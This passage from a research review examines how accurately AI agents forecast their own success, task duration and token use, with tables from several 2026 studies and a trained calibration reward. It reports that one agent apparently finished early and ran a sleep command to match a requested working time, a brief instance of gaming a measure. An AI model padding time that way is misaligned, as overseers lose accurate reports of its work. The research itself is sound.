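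Seeing the finished patch didn't help either. Discrimination fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically reliable by itself, though all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the assessor initially put the chance of success at 45 per cent because the agent would need to know an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing a tidy patch, the assessor raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

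The assessors could read the code but not run it, so an agent that tests its own patches might judge them better. Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before work began, all three predicted the same result, pass or fail, on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

Barkan and colleagues instead asked the working model for an estimate after each command it issued, on 499 easier software tasks. All ten models they tested were overconfident. Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour's assessors of Claude Opus became less confident. The two studies used different models and also gave them different roles. Kaddour's assessor read another agent's unfinished work and had instructions to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan's models judged their own work as they did it.

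### Terminal tasks

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared two small models with the much larger GLM-5.2 on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands at a terminal. Before starting each task, the models saw only its description and gave a probability of success.

| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence gap | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence gap |
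|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models gave lower forecasts on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but their success rates fell slightly more. With the payoffs above, GLM-5.2 would be right to accept the average task on either benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B would lose about 1.8 per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although its forecasts imply a gain of more than 4.

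The averages hide large differences between tasks. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18 per cent chance on one task, which was a useful warning because it solved that task only once in 32 attempts. On another task it gave itself 88 per cent and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also gave itself 88 per cent on that task and solved it 26 times, so the two models may have been judging how hard the task sounded rather than how well they could do it.

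In this comparison, the stronger model estimated its own limits more accurately, but the pattern may not hold generally because only three models were compared. Barkan and colleagues found this trend among the Claude models they tested but not among the GPT or Llama models.

### Time and cost

Agents tend to overestimate how long tasks will take them, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three current agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then had them do the tasks with no time limit.

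| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |

The medians make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

Astra did much better when the researchers told it how long to work, and finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish early and then ran a sleep command. An agent that can wait has some power to make its predicted finishing time come true, as Velleman's diner can make it true that she orders red wine, but waiting doesn't teach the agent how long the task takes.

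In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested older models on shorter tasks and found larger overestimates. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. He suggests that models were trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed, which depends on the hardware. He also gave models pairs of tasks in which the one that sounded harder was quicker for them. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs, which is worse than chance. Models' estimates do reflect some difference between machines and people. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that two models gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled human than for themselves.

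However, agents underestimate how many tokens they will use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models inspect 500 software tasks and predict their own token use in completing them. All eight predicted too few. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and two models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

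The underestimates were worst for input, the text that a model reads. An agent usually rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 50,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the agent has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens. A forecast based on the length of the final history will miss most of this. Part of the error is unavoidable, because token use varies even when the same model repeats the same task. Among four such runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest.

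### Whether models err for the same reasons as people

Agents overestimate how long they will take, whereas the students underestimated it. Agents also underestimate how many tokens they will use and overestimate how often they will succeed. General optimism would explain the errors about tokens and success but not the error about time, so separate causes seem more likely than one shared bias. The studies used different models and tasks, however, so the comparison isn't exact. Agents seem to base their time estimates on human knowledge of how long tasks take, and they may underestimate tokens because they overlook repeated reading.

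Agents' errors about success resemble human planning errors more closely. Buehler's students described how they expected the work to go without mentioning how earlier work had turned out. Kaddour's assessors mistook reasonable-looking patches for working ones, and were less overconfident when they had to look for faults.

People, though, are less optimistic about other people's work than about their own, and models don't show this pattern consistently. In a small test, GPT's average estimate of the chance of success was 74 per cent for its own patches and 51 per cent for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72 per cent for its own and 91 per cent for GPT's. All four averages were too high. These results are evidence against attributing the overconfidence to pride in one's own work or to any special inside view an agent has of itself. They fit the earlier finding that models' descriptions of themselves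 draw on a general theory of how AI systems behave. Having another model make the forecast may therefore help little, although it should help if models erred as people do.

### Whether a record does better than introspection

Gemini 3 Pro would have done better to rely on its past success rate than on its own judgement. Knowing only that 22 per cent of its past patches had worked, it would have declined the average task and saved 1.7. Kaddour and colleagues also used known outcomes to rescale GPT's estimates, which were off by 42 percentage points on average before rescaling and by about 1 afterwards. Telling GPT to look for bugs had reduced the error only to 30 points, and had done so by lowering its estimates about equally for good and bad patches. Rescaling does not help distinguish good patches from bad ones either, because it corrects the level of the estimates but leaves their order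 unchanged.

An agent also has to use its past results, and some models hardly do. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row and could see its earlier contracts and their results. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting or declining every offer would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

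Experience led Sonnet to set a stricter standard for accepting tasks, but it did not improve Sonnet's existing, limited ability to tell which tasks it would complete. Its stated probabilities of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and every model still put its average chance of success above one half after failing half the time. Similarly, the students who recalled their late assignments forecast as hopefully as before. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made it harder for them to learn from their past results.

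Training can build the record into the model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state, at every step of a simulated household chore, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. If *c* is that confidence, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main part of the reward was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is 0.2, the expected reward is 0.84 for a forecast of 0.2 and 0.48 for a forecast of 0.8.

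Training reduced the average error in the model's confidence from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from lower confidence overall. The model succeeded at about a fifth of its tasks both before and after training, while its average stated confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16. Its confidence also became better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Of the early steps about which it was most confident, 49 per cent belonged to successful attempts before training and 56 to 66 per cent did afterwards.

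The trained model improved at recognising which tasks it would fail, but when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, it was no better than the untrained model at telling them apart. In a second environment, a set of text adventures, it did get better at distinguishing such attempts, but only in the first few steps. An agent trained this way would be better at deciding which tasks to accept than at noticing that an attempt has started to go wrong.

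A simple external measure may work better for that second purpose. Hathidara analyzed recorded runs from three environments and found that in two of them, the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output predicted failure better than the trained model's confidence did. These measures aren't available at the start, when an agent has to decide whether to accept the task.
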